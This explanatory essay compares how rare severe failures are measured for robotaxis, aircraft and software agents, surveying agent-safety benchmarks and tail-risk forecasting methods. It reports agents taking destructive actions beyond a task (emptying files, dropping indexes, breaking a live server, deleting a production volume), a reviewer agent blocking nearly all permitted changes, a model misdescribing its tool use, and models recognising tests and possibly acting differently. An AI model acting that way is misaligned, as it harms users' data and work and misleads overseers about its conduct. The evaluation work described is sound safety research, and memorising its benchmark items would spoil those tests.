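CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* reports that Waymo, when asked about the investigation, cited its overall record, including twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. That figure is relevant because the danger is that a car will hit a child on foot, but it hardly tests how the cars behave around stopped school buses. If one of these violations had killed a child, the number of serious crashes would have risen from three to four, and Waymo's headline reduction in such crashes would have dropped from 95% to 93%.

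The absence of collisions so far is also weak evidence about how dangerous each violation is. Reuters, in a report carried by Claims Journal, counted 25 recorded violations in Austin and Atlanta combined. By the exact version of the rule of three, 25 violations without a collision are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a collision rate of up to 11% per violation. The true rate is probably much lower, given how often human drivers commit the same violation.

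NHTSA's statement that the majority of incidents came after the fix is also easy to misread. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, while the period after it lasted almost a year. If there were 20 incidents before the fix and 30 after, and the later period had 35 school weeks, then 60% of the incidents came after the fix, but the weekly rate fell from 2.2 to 0.9. Waymo's mileage was also growing, and its published totals suggest about four million miles a week in spring 2026, twice the figure from the previous autumn. So the fix may have helped a great deal, though it plainly didn't end the problem.

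To settle this, we would need to know how many times Waymo's cars encountered a stopped school bus before and after the fix. If they encountered 400 a week in Austin, the district's count of 1.5 violations a week would be about 1 in 270 encounters. If they encountered 4,000, it would be about 1 in 2,700. Both calculations leave out unrecorded violations.

A comparison with human drivers has the same gap. Five other vehicles also passed the bus in Austin on 12 January, but a single stop can't provide a rate. According to the recall report that NHTSA published, Waymo's safety board looked at how often people pass school buses improperly, but the report gives no figures. Waymo believes its cars do better than people and could well be right, but nobody outside the company can check this without the number of violations per encounter for both.

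Construction zones are another such case. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several drove past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Some of those incidents may fall outside the published crash comparison, which excludes freeways.

The government may already have the number of school-bus encounters on file. In a letter to Waymo, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, when each incident occurred, and which software version was in use. With that data, anyone could calculate a violation rate for each version and see whether the fix worked.

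## Can tests for rare severe failures be built for software agents?

A regulator can ask for a rate of school-bus violations because people agree on what a stopped school bus is and how to count a car's encounters with one. Software agents have no agreed unit of exposure. If an agent makes 50 tool calls per job and deletes something important once in 1,000 jobs, it also does so once in 50,000 calls, and its vendor can quote either figure. The mix of jobs differs between companies and is mostly private, and no public authority records the accidents. The harm from an action also depends on where and when the agent takes it. Restarting a shop's database may bother nobody at midnight but can stop the shop from taking orders at noon.

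Simulation is easier for software agents than for driving in one respect, because a tester can run the same database program that a company uses, while a driving simulator has to imitate tyres and weather. The tester still has to invent everything around the program, such as the records, the permissions and the colleagues.

For software agents, as in driving, the rate of a severe failure is how often a dangerous situation occurs multiplied by the chance that the agent fails in it. Driving researchers use recorded traffic to estimate how often dangerous situations occur. Most tests of software agents measure only the chance of failure, in situations that the tester chose.

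### Planting a hazard in an ordinary task

*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) hides hazards in 150 ordinary coding tasks. In one, the user wants a script that appends a second file to a first and renumbers the lines. The original task required the script to work when run more than once, and the altered version adds that it must not append the same content again. An agent can satisfy this by emptying the second file after copying it, which destroys data the user never asked it to change. After the run, one program checks the merged file and another checks whether the second file is intact, so no person or language model has to judge the result.

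| Agent | Completed the task | Completed it but did the harm | Completed it safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% | 50.7% | 44.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.3% | 56.2% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 89.3% | 53.7% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.7% | 72.0% | 26.7% |

The agent that completed the most tasks also did the most harm. But these percentages don't measure how often agents do harm in ordinary use, because Chen and colleagues kept a task only if a weaker agent had already completed it and done the harm. A language model reworded each original task and wrote a test for a particular kind of damage. If the weaker agent did no damage, the model tried again, for up to five attempts in total. The first rewording worked in 16% to 21% of cases, depending on which model wrote it, and the success rate rose to between 64% and 71% after five attempts.

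Some of the tasks are also questionable. Reviewers accepted 21 of the 25 they checked as realistic requests with a working test for a harm the user wouldn't expect. Even if the same share of all 150 tasks is faulty, and the agents triggered the harm test on every faulty one, they still did harm on about half of the sound tasks.

PostgresAI's *PGAIBench and AAA* (2026) plants hazards in live databases. Models had to change a main server and its copy while other programs were using them. One hazard is an index (a structure that speeds up searches) that looks unused on the main server but is needed on the copy. Grok 4.7 dropped such indexes and crippled the copy. Claude Fable 5.2 tied for the top score, but on one task it restarted the server in all five attempts, violating an unstated rule, and three of those attempts broke the live main server.

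A failure that occurs in all five attempts is probably not intermittent, but it can still be rare in use if the situation that causes it seldom comes up. Planted hazards are best at finding this kind of failure. PostgresAI sells database tools, including products related to the safeguards it recommends, so an independent repeat would be useful.

### Breaking the tools

Engineers often test a system by deliberately breaking one part of it, a method called fault injection. For an agent, that part is usually a tool. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, put software between six models and their tools and made one tool call go wrong partway through a task. In some trials, the tool timed out, had disappeared or rejected a renamed setting, and the agent received an error message. In others, the tool returned a believable but wrong value, such as a number that was off by 20% to 60%.

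Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an error message, 58.8% of trials with a wrong value, and 26.8% of trials with no injected fault. If the 26.8% background rate also applies when a value is wrong, the agents detected only about 44% of the wrong values. An extra instruction to check every result made no difference.

The effect on the outcome is harder to measure. Kraishan compared the final state of each faulty run with that of a clean run by the same model. But two clean runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, so a mismatch often wasn't caused by the fault. Only the missing tool clearly lowered the match rate, to 39.9%. The study used fairly small or old models, and it didn't measure the harm agents did by acting on wrong values.

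A tester also has to decide how common each fault should be. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) based its mix of faults on 57,240 public discussions of problems and code changes in tools that agents use. About 71% of the injected faults were explicit errors, 19% were wrong or malformed results, and the rest were delays and missing replies. Under this mix, the average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. A model with 120 billion parameters kept no larger a share of its score than one with 20 billion.

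This is a real attempt to match the mix of faults in deployment, but it reflects what people report. Someone whose tool fails for ten seconds will probably try again instead of complaining, so permanent faults are more likely to be reported, and 91% of the injected faults were permanent. The score also measures quality instead of harm. An agent that reports a permanently broken tool and stops has done the right thing, even though the task remains unfinished.

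An agent can act on a false result for different reasons. In *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026), an airline's booking tool falsely reported that it had changed a reservation. An agent that looks up the reservation afterwards can see the mistake. Across this and three other kinds of fault, there were 44 runs in which the agent relied on the false information and evidence against it also appeared. The evidence appeared before the agent first used the affected information in only 17 of those runs. In the other 27 it came later, so the agents hadn't ignored it at that point, although some could have checked sooner. The customer is equally misled in both cases, but a developer would need different fixes.

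### Emulated tools

Building a working copy of a bank, a clinic's records and a smart home takes a lot of effort. ToolEmu (2023) avoided this by using a language model to simulate the tools. When the agent asks to transfer money, for instance, the model writes a plausible reply from the bank. A second model then rates the agent's safety from the record of the test. ToolEmu had 144 test cases covering 311 tools in 36 toolkits, and testers could add a new tool by describing it in text instead of programming it.

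*LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used ToolEmu to study why agents take risks. It tested models in three ways on 328 runs in which an agent had done something risky. Models recognised the risk over 98% of the time when asked about it in general terms, such as whether it is dangerous to delete files without checking their importance. They recognised it 78.2% of the time on average when shown the record of the run. When they had to take over just before the risky step, they acted safely in only 13.3% of cases.

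The models are now old, and the runs had all gone wrong before, so 13.3% is far below what a typical task would give. The gap between the three tests is more informative, because it shows that asking an agent whether a rare hazard is dangerous doesn't establish that the agent will avoid it.

A model that emulates a tool may invent replies that the real tool would never give. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, reduced this problem for coding agents at OpenAI. They gave the emulating model the record of the original job, the code as it stood at the time, past replies from the same tools and read-only access to some live services. Another model then saw a real ending and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% with them, close to the 50%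 expected from random guessing.

The result is impressive, but the simulator and the judge were both based on GPT-5.4 and may share blind spots. The test also covered ordinary jobs. Past tool replies probably include few examples from just after someone has deleted a production volume, so the simulation may be least accurate for the most severe failures.

### Letting a model search for scenarios

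People who write hazards by hand can include only the ones they think of. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoElicit, a system that automates the search. It starts with harmless tasks on a real operating system. One model proposes a plausible harm and rewords the request slightly to make that harm more likely. Other models reject wordings that are unrealistic or that request the harm. The agent then attempts the task. If it does no harm, AutoElicit uses the record of the attempt to rewrite the request, up to ten times.

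In one case, the user wanted a restricted account for remote access. The agent turned on password login for the entire machine, which made every account easier to break into.

AutoElicit started from 361 reworded requests. It got Claude Haiku 4.5 to act harmfully on up to 72.5% of those about the operating system and 60.8% of those involving several applications. It rated about one in ten of all outcomes as high or critical in severity. When people checked a sample of the harms it reported, they confirmed 79.5%.

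To show that the rewording caused the harm, the main comparison used only tasks on which the agent had done no harm in five runs of the original request. Five runs are too few to establish that the original request is safe. An agent that does harm 5% of the time has a 77% chance of doing none in five runs, and a 40% chance of doing harm at least once in ten more. Some of AutoElicit's successes may therefore come from running the agent more times rather than from the rewording.

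The hazards seem to expose weaknesses that different agents share. Jones, Zhang and colleagues gave seven other agents 117 requests that people had verified, three times each. Depending on the agent, between 35% and 54% of the requests led to harm at least once. The tasks in *VeriHarm-Bench* also exposed failures in agents that were stronger than any used to build it.

AutoElicit resembles adaptive stress testing, which searches for likely crashes in driving simulators that can assign a probability to events such as a pedestrian suddenly stepping out. But AutoElicit checks that a request is realistic without estimating what share of users would write it, which could be one in a hundred or one in ten million.

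### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures that hadn't yet appeared in a test. A language model can give different answers to the same query, so their method uses the query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that an answer shows a particular behaviour. If 3 of 1,000 answers to a query show the behaviour, its elicitation probability is about 0.3%. A tester who asks for one answer will probably not see the behaviour, even though this query is about 1,000 times more likely to produce it than one with a probability of 0.0003%.

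Much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and using more queries tends to turn up higher ones. The method estimates how fast the highest value grows. It first converts each probability *p* into a score:

*ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a straight line. If one query in *n* has a score of *ψ* or more, then

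ln(1/*n*) = *aψ* + *b*

The tester measures about 1,000 queries, fits *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores, and extends the line to 100,000 queries or more.

Suppose the tenth-highest of 1,000 queries has an elicitation probability of 0.01% and the highest has 0.1%. For simplicity, the line here passes through just these two points. When *n* rises from 100 to 1,000, −ln *p* falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. On a straight line, it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in *n*.

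| Queries | Highest elicitation probability expected | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.56% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | Forecast |

The same line gives two other forecasts. One is the share of queries with an elicitation probability above some threshold, such as 50%. The other is the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once when the model answers each query once:

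1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

This can be large even if no single query is dangerous.

Most of the accuracy figures come from requests for dangerous information, where Jones, Tong and colleagues could check forecasts against up to 90,000 further queries. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, the predicted highest probability was within a factor of ten of the true one 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, starting from as few as 100 queries, this fell to 72%. The average error across all sizes was equivalent to a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than that. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries instead of only the ten with the highest probabilities.

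Another experiment is closer to accidental failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of instructions like those a company might give a model, such as to act as a medical or sales assistant. The model then chose between two actions, one of which was undesirable, for instance because it gave the model more power. When no instructions in the test made the model prefer the undesirable action, the researchers forecast what share of the instructions would. Their forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 on average, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method.

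The method assumes that queries in use come from the same distribution as the test queries. This was true in the experiments because the same model generated both. A new group of customers or a new tool could break the assumption. The method also assumes that the straight line continues beyond the data, and a line fitted to ten points is sensitive to chance.

Tool-using agents would take more computation to test. For much of their work on dangerous information, Jones, Tong and colleagues avoided repeated sampling by calculating the probability of one particular harmful sentence directly from the model. But an agent can delete a database through many different sequences of steps, so a tester would have to run each task many times. Running each of 1,000 tasks 100 times takes 100,000 runs, and a task with a 0.01% chance of disaster per run would still have a 99% chance of showing no failure,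 so the ten highest scores would mostly reflect luck.

### Later estimators

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured elicitation probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking the original model repeatedly would take. They altered the model's internal activity so that it misbehaved more often, sampled answers from the altered version, and used importance sampling to estimate how often the original would misbehave. The method could estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers.

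They also found that innocent-looking changes in wording often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A model rewrote each of 309 requests in 25 ways with roughly the same meaning, and in one case the probability rose from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. Testing a planted hazard with only one wording may therefore be a poor guide to how an agent handles that situation in general.

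Angell and colleagues used their estimates to forecast the worst query in a new set, with good results. But the new set was only a little over twice as large as the old one, and both contained rewordings of the same requests, so this was much easier than forecasting from 1,000 queries to 100,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, and Angell and colleagues leave extending it to agents for future work.

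*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes *RareTrap*, a method that needs no such access. It generates random prompts, keeps the fraction that produce the worst behaviour, makes variations on those, and repeats. Multiplying the fractions estimates the probability of a failure. If the method keeps the worst 10% twice and 20% of the last batch reach the failure threshold, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.2%. As few as 200 runs can be enough.

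The estimate applies to the random prompts, which were constructed mathematically rather than written by users. Eshra and colleagues say that it isn't the failure rate in deployment. They studied answers that were far too long or repetitive, which can waste money but are unlike an agent's irreversible actions.

### Checking forecasts against real use

Williams and colleagues compared two ways of predicting how often new OpenAI models would misbehave after release. The first used deliberately difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For the second, they took recent real conversations, removed the last reply, and had the new model write a replacement. After release, they measured the same behaviours in real conversations.

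The rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, while the difficult prompts did so in 7, which is little better than chance. The sample is small, and it came from chat conversations rather than agents' work. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about planted hazards, because testers often select them in the same way as the difficult prompts, by keeping whatever an earlier model got wrong.

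Replays can also greatly underestimate rare failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. But for GPT-5.4, the forecast was that the model would use a web browser as a calculator and present this as a search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times as high. Across all 20 behaviours, the replay was no more accurate on average than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model.

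The replay can't measure behaviours that occur less often than about once in 200,000 messages, so OpenAI recommends keeping targeted tests for rare, severe risks.

Combining the two methods can offset the weaknesses of each. A developer can search the logs of real jobs to count how often a dangerous situation occurs, such as a credential mismatch alongside an all-access token, and then plant that situation in test runs to measure how often the agent fails in it. This works only for hazards someone has thought to search for, and only if the planted situations resemble the real ones.

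### Recognisable tests and known hazards

Agents may behave differently when a situation looks artificial. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test. It labelled 99% to 100% of the records from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. The model seemed to rely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py".

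A model that can recognise a test when asked may not notice one while working, or may notice and act no differently. If it does act differently, the test could make it look safer or more dangerous than it is. An agent that suspects a test may take extra care, while one that concludes the database contains only dummy data may delete it more readily. A tester can check for this effect by running the same hazard in an obviously artificial setting and in one rebuilt from real work. If the results differ, the realistic version is the better guide.

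Developers who know which hazards are in a test can train their agents on them. This helps users if the same hazards occur in real work, but the score is then no longer evidence of how the agents handle other hazards. Testers can keep some hazards private or generate new ones for each release. The method behind *VeriHarm-Bench* makes generating them fairly easy, because it can start from any coding task that already has a test for correctness.

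An agent might also learn to stop whenever a task resembles a known hazard, even when the task is harmless. In the database tests, Claude Haiku 5.5 reviewed proposed changes and blocked almost all of them, which prevents accidents but makes the reviewer useless. To catch this, a tester can pair each hazard with a harmless version that looks similar, such as an index that is unused on both servers. A good agent should drop that index and keep the one that only looks unused.

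## When should a rare severe failure outweigh a better average?

An agent that never dropped a database index would avoid one kind of mistake, but it would also leave useful work undone. Once tests show how often an agent does damage and how often it stops for no good reason, someone has to decide how to trade one off against the other. People have argued for years about a similar choice with self-driving cars. Some think the goal should be to minimize total harm, while others think certain failures are unacceptable even if total harm falls.

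### Deciding by total harm

On the first view, people should use a system that lowers total harm, even if some of its failures are new or fall mostly on one group. Holding the system back leaves everyone with the more harmful alternative. The people it would save count as much as the people it would harm, even though nobody can identify the ones it would save.

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves made this case in RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared allowing the sale of self-driving cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of their 500 scenarios.

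| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% better than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Years until they drive 80% of all miles | 40 | 30 |
| US lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Early release saved more lives in the long term in all 500 scenarios, and in the short term in most of them. In the two scenarios above, waiting 20 years results in 520,000 more deaths, an average of 26,000 per year of delay.

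The size of that gap depends on the assumption that self-driving cars improve faster when more of them are on the road. In the early-release scenario, the cars are about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035, five years before the late-release cars go on sale. Waiting therefore never produces safer cars than early release does, and only makes people adopt them faster once they go on sale.

Waymo's record is some evidence against this assumption. The company achieved its low crash rate with a fleet of about 4,000 cars, without first selling mediocre ones to the public. But the same record makes delay look more harmful now, because these cars are already much safer than human drivers.

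Kalra thought self-driving cars should probably go on sale at some point after they beat the average driver but before they are nearly perfect. She warned in RAND's article that a backlash after one crash could halt the whole industry.

Positive risk balance is the principle that self-driving cars should cause less harm than human drivers, or at least no more. A German government ethics commission made it a condition for licensing in 2017. The commission also held that once cars meet this condition, the remaining risks can be acceptable if they are technically unavoidable. Many severe failures are avoidable, so a better average would not make them acceptable under this standard.

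### Failures that a lower total doesn't excuse

In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, the engineer Philip Koopman imagines that self-driving cars replace every human driver in the US overnight. Road deaths fall from about 40,000 a year to 10,000. But all 10,000 victims are children on marked crosswalks in school zones, and in every case the car was speeding and had just run a red light. Koopman thinks the public would reject these cars, and with good reason.

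He calls such a pattern a risk hot spot, meaning a set of incidents with something identifiable in common, such as a group of victims, a broken traffic law or a design fault. By this definition, Waymo's school-bus violations were a hot spot even though nobody was hurt.

Koopman and Widen (2024) argue in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that a good average shouldn't excuse negligent driving by a computer. Courts judge a driver by what happened in the particular case, so someone who has saved 1,000 lives is still guilty of a later homicide.

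They also point out that a better average can hide a harmful component. Suppose a company adds automatic emergency braking and self-driving software to its cars, and deaths fall by 10% compared with the average car on the road. If the braking system accounts for the whole improvement and the software makes the cars slightly less safe, the company could save more lives by leaving the software out. One analysis they cite estimated that early users of a driver-assistance feature crashed 11% more often with it switched on.

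Koopman's thought experiment is persuasive partly because the fault looks easy to fix. If the fix took three months, keeping the self-driving cars off the road until then would cause 7,500 more deaths than letting them drive, since human drivers would kill 10,000 people in that time and the cars would kill 2,500. But if the cars stayed out of school zones meanwhile, almost no one would die. A supporter of the total-harm view should choose that option too.

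The two views give different answers only if nobody can fix the fault or keep the cars out of situations that trigger it. The total-harm view then favours using the cars and accepting the 10,000 deaths, while Koopman would reject the cars. His case rests partly on predicting that the public won't tolerate such deaths, but a supporter of the total-harm view can include the harm from a backlash in the total, much as Kalra did. The rest of his case is a moral claim about how harm is distributed, which can't be settled by estimating total harm.

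### Aviation's severity classes

Aircraft engineers consider the total but also set strict limits on the worst failures. The US aviation regulator's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (FAA, 2024), gives the maximum allowed probability for any one failure in each of the severity classes mentioned earlier.

| Class | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Some discomfort, slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
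| Major | Possible injuries, much more work for the crew | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A few people seriously injured or killed | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The last figure dates back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that the aircraft's own systems caused about 10% of them. They wanted all catastrophic system failures together to stay below that rate, and assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 ways to fail catastrophically. Each one therefore got an equal share:

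10⁻⁶ × 0.1 / 100 = 10⁻⁹

So the limit for each failure began as a share of a limit on the total. Meeting the limit for each failure keeps the total low only if the list of failures is short enough. An aircraft with 1,000 ways to fail catastrophically could meet the limit for each and still have one catastrophic failure per million hours, the same as the original rate of severe accidents from all causes. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the method for software agents, because nobody has a complete list of the ways an agent could do great harm.

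Engineers can't establish by testing alone that a failure is this rare, because by the rule of three they would need 3 billion flight hours without one. Instead, they calculate the probability from the failure rates of the parts. If a catastrophe requires two independent parts to fail in the same hour, and their hourly failure rates are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, its probability is 1 in a billion per hour.

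US rules also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, and the FAA allows only narrow exceptions. A calculated probability of 1 in a billion isn't enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

The PocketOS deletion would have failed the single-failure test, because one mistaken request was enough to destroy the volume. Railway's 48-hour delay would have been a second barrier if it had applied to that request. A review of each request by another copy of the same model would be a weaker barrier, since both copies might make the same mistake. The FAA tells engineers to look for shared causes of failure like this.

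The guidance also limits how far a manufacturer can lower a failure rate by averaging in easy conditions. If an aircraft's design allows it to fly in cloud, engineers should usually assume it is in cloud when they calculate the probability of a failure there. The same principle supports counting Waymo's violations per stopped school bus.

### A separate limit for each class

Let *f* be the rate of failures in a severity class and *s* their severity. A rule based on total harm sets one limit, *H*:

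*f*₁*s*₁ + *f*₂*s*₂ + … ≤ *H*

A rule based on classes sets a limit *L* for each:

*f*₁ ≤ *L*₁, *f*₂ ≤ *L*₂, …

The first rule lets a fall in *f*₁ offset a rise in *f*₂, but the second doesn't, because it limits each rate separately.

Suppose the current version of an agent has 5,000 minor failures and 1 severe failure in 100,000 jobs, while a new version has 1,000 minor failures and 8 severe ones. If a minor failure does 1 unit of harm and a severe one does 400, as in the online shop, total harm falls from 5,400 to 4,200. A company that looks only at total harm would release the new version, but a company that allows at most 2 severe failures per 100,000 jobs would reject it, even if it had no minor failures.

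Koopman wants this kind of rule for self-driving cars. The cars would have to lower total harm and also meet other requirements, such as putting vulnerable groups at no extra risk and not breaking traffic law without justification. He accepts that nobody should hold back cars that meet all the requirements just because they aren't perfect. The Princeton researchers treat safety as a constraint for much the same reason, and report it separately from their overall reliability score.

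One objection is that the company has rejected a version that does 1,200 fewer units of harm. If the company's severity figures are right, the limit has made its customers worse off.

### Where the two sides part

People disagree partly about how far to trust those figures. The new version has 4,000 fewer minor failures and 7 more severe ones, so it does more harm if a severe failure is more than about 571 times as bad as a minor one. The company's estimate is 400, which isn't far below that. If it thinks 400 and 1,000 are equally likely, the average is 700, and the total-harm view also favours the old version. A limit on severe failures makes more sense when the severity estimate is this uncertain, because the company only has to decide which failures count as severe.

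People also disagree about how much it matters that a harm can't be undone. This hardly helps to choose between computer and human drivers, because a death is equally permanent whoever was driving. It matters more for software agents, where the alternative to a risky action is often a delay. If an agent waits an hour for permission to delete a database, the company loses an hour, but if it deletes the only copy, the data is gone for good. A supporter of the total-harm view can allow for this by giving permanent losses a much higher severity.

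The hardest disagreement is over who bears the harm. Koopman imagines robotaxis that never kill a passenger but triple pedestrian deaths. Cars killed about 7,500 US pedestrians in 2022, so total road deaths would fall by 44%, from about 40,000 to 22,500, but pedestrians would face three times the risk so that other people could travel safely. A European Commission ethics report cited by Koopman and Widen recommends that no category of road user should face a higher risk than before, even if the total risk falls.

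The total-harm argument is much easier to accept when every group is at least slightly better off. Pedestrians may never have agreed to the risk from human drivers either, and today's distribution of deaths may not be fair, but that doesn't explain why pedestrians should accept three times as much risk.

The same problem arises with software agents. PocketOS chose its coding agent and would have benefited from any time it saved, but the deletion also hurt the car-rental businesses that relied on PocketOS's software. A company that puts only its own data at risk is more justified in deciding by its own expected total.

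### When caution does more harm

A system can also cause harm by being too cautious. Koopman and Widen note that self-driving cars get hit from behind when they brake for no visible reason, and that they have blocked emergency services by stopping in the road. In an example based on a real robotaxi crash, a car began a left turn across oncoming traffic, calculated that it might collide with a speeding car, and stopped in that car's lane, where the two collided.

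Software agents can also be too cautious. In the office tests, telling agents to stop and ask reduced both the unauthorised changes they made and the number of tasks they completed. Whether that is a good trade depends on what happens to the unfinished work.

Suppose a company has 100,000 database jobs. Agent J does 98% of them and hands the rest to the company's staff. It deletes something important in 1 of every 10,000 jobs it does. Agent K, which is more cautious, does only 60% of the jobs and hands over the rest. It makes the same mistake in 1 of every 50,000 jobs it does. The table shows how many severe failures to expect, depending on how careful the staff are with the jobs they receive.

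| | Agent J | Agent K |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs handed to staff | 2,000 | 40,000 |
| Severe failures by the agent | 9.8 | 1.2 |
| **Total, if staff fail in 1 of 2,000 jobs** | **10.8** | **21.2** |
| **Total, if staff fail in 1 of 20,000 jobs** | **9.9** | **3.2** |

K itself causes severe failures about one-eighth as often as J. A hard gate that allows no severe failures in a test of 10,000 jobs would pass K 89% of the time and J 38%. But if the staff make a severe mistake in more than about 1 of 4,400 jobs, the company will have more severe failures with K than with J.

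With the more careful staff, K prevents 6.7 severe failures but sends back 38,000 more jobs. At 20 minutes per job, the extra work takes about 12,700 hours, or 1,900 hours for each severe failure prevented. That would be worthwhile if each failure destroyed the company's only customer records, but probably not if a backup could restore them in an afternoon.

These figures assume that the returned jobs are as risky as the rest. An agent with good judgement would return the most dangerous jobs, which would help if the staff handle them better than the agent does. Returning jobs at random, or only because they resemble a known hazard, would not have this benefit.

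People also aren't always an available or reliable fallback. A remote assistant for a Waymo car gave the wrong answer to the car's query about a school bus in Austin. The FAA lets aircraft manufacturers count on the crew to deal with a failure only if doing so takes no exceptional skill or strength and doesn't interfere with the crew's other safety tasks. It also says that calculating a reliable probability of crew error isn't currently feasible. A company comparing J and K can better estimate how often its staff make errors by reviewing a sample of their past work.

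### What the rules required in late 2026

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), a driverless vehicle poses an "unreasonable risk" if its overall risk to occupants and other road users is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable conditions. The Commission's amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), mainly adds requirements for automated parking and leaves this definition unchanged.

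The law also contains requirements that a good average can't offset. The vehicle must, for instance, obey local traffic rules and not put its occupants' lives ahead of those of people outside. But the law sets no separate limit on the risk to pedestrians, and manufacturers define their own acceptance criteria. Under the definition of unreasonable risk alone, fewer passenger deaths could still make up for more pedestrian deaths.

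The first global rules for fully driverless systems rely mainly on a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe. A United Nations forum adopted the rules on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026), and they take effect in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). The drafts depended more on the safety case and on monitoring vehicles in use than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to a record of the forum's March session on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

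The UN rules require a vehicle to drive at least as well as a competent human driver and to pose no unreasonable risk, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). This is stricter than a comparison with the average driver. Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let manufacturers choose how to make the comparison, for example with crash data or a model of how a careful driver behaves. Such a model would be better than crash data at revealing a fault like the one with school buses, provided the tests included a stopped bus.

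US regulators don't approve cars before sale, but they can require a recall if they later find a specific safety defect. Koopman notes that a high overall crash rate hardly ever leads to a recall. The system can therefore deal with a specific defect while missing a car that is slightly worse than others in every situation. Comparing average crash rates can reveal that the car is worse, but it can also hide a severe defect that appears only in rare situations.

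None of these rules covers software agents, but a company could use the same ideas to decide when to release one. It could require that a new version do no more expected harm than the current one, and that severe failures stay below a separate limit. Confirming a limit of 2 severe failures per 100,000 jobs would take about 150,000 runs without a severe failure, so a stricter limit would depend on barriers such as delayed deletion. Both requirements should count the delays and mistakes on jobs the agent hands back, or an agent could pass by refusing most of its work.
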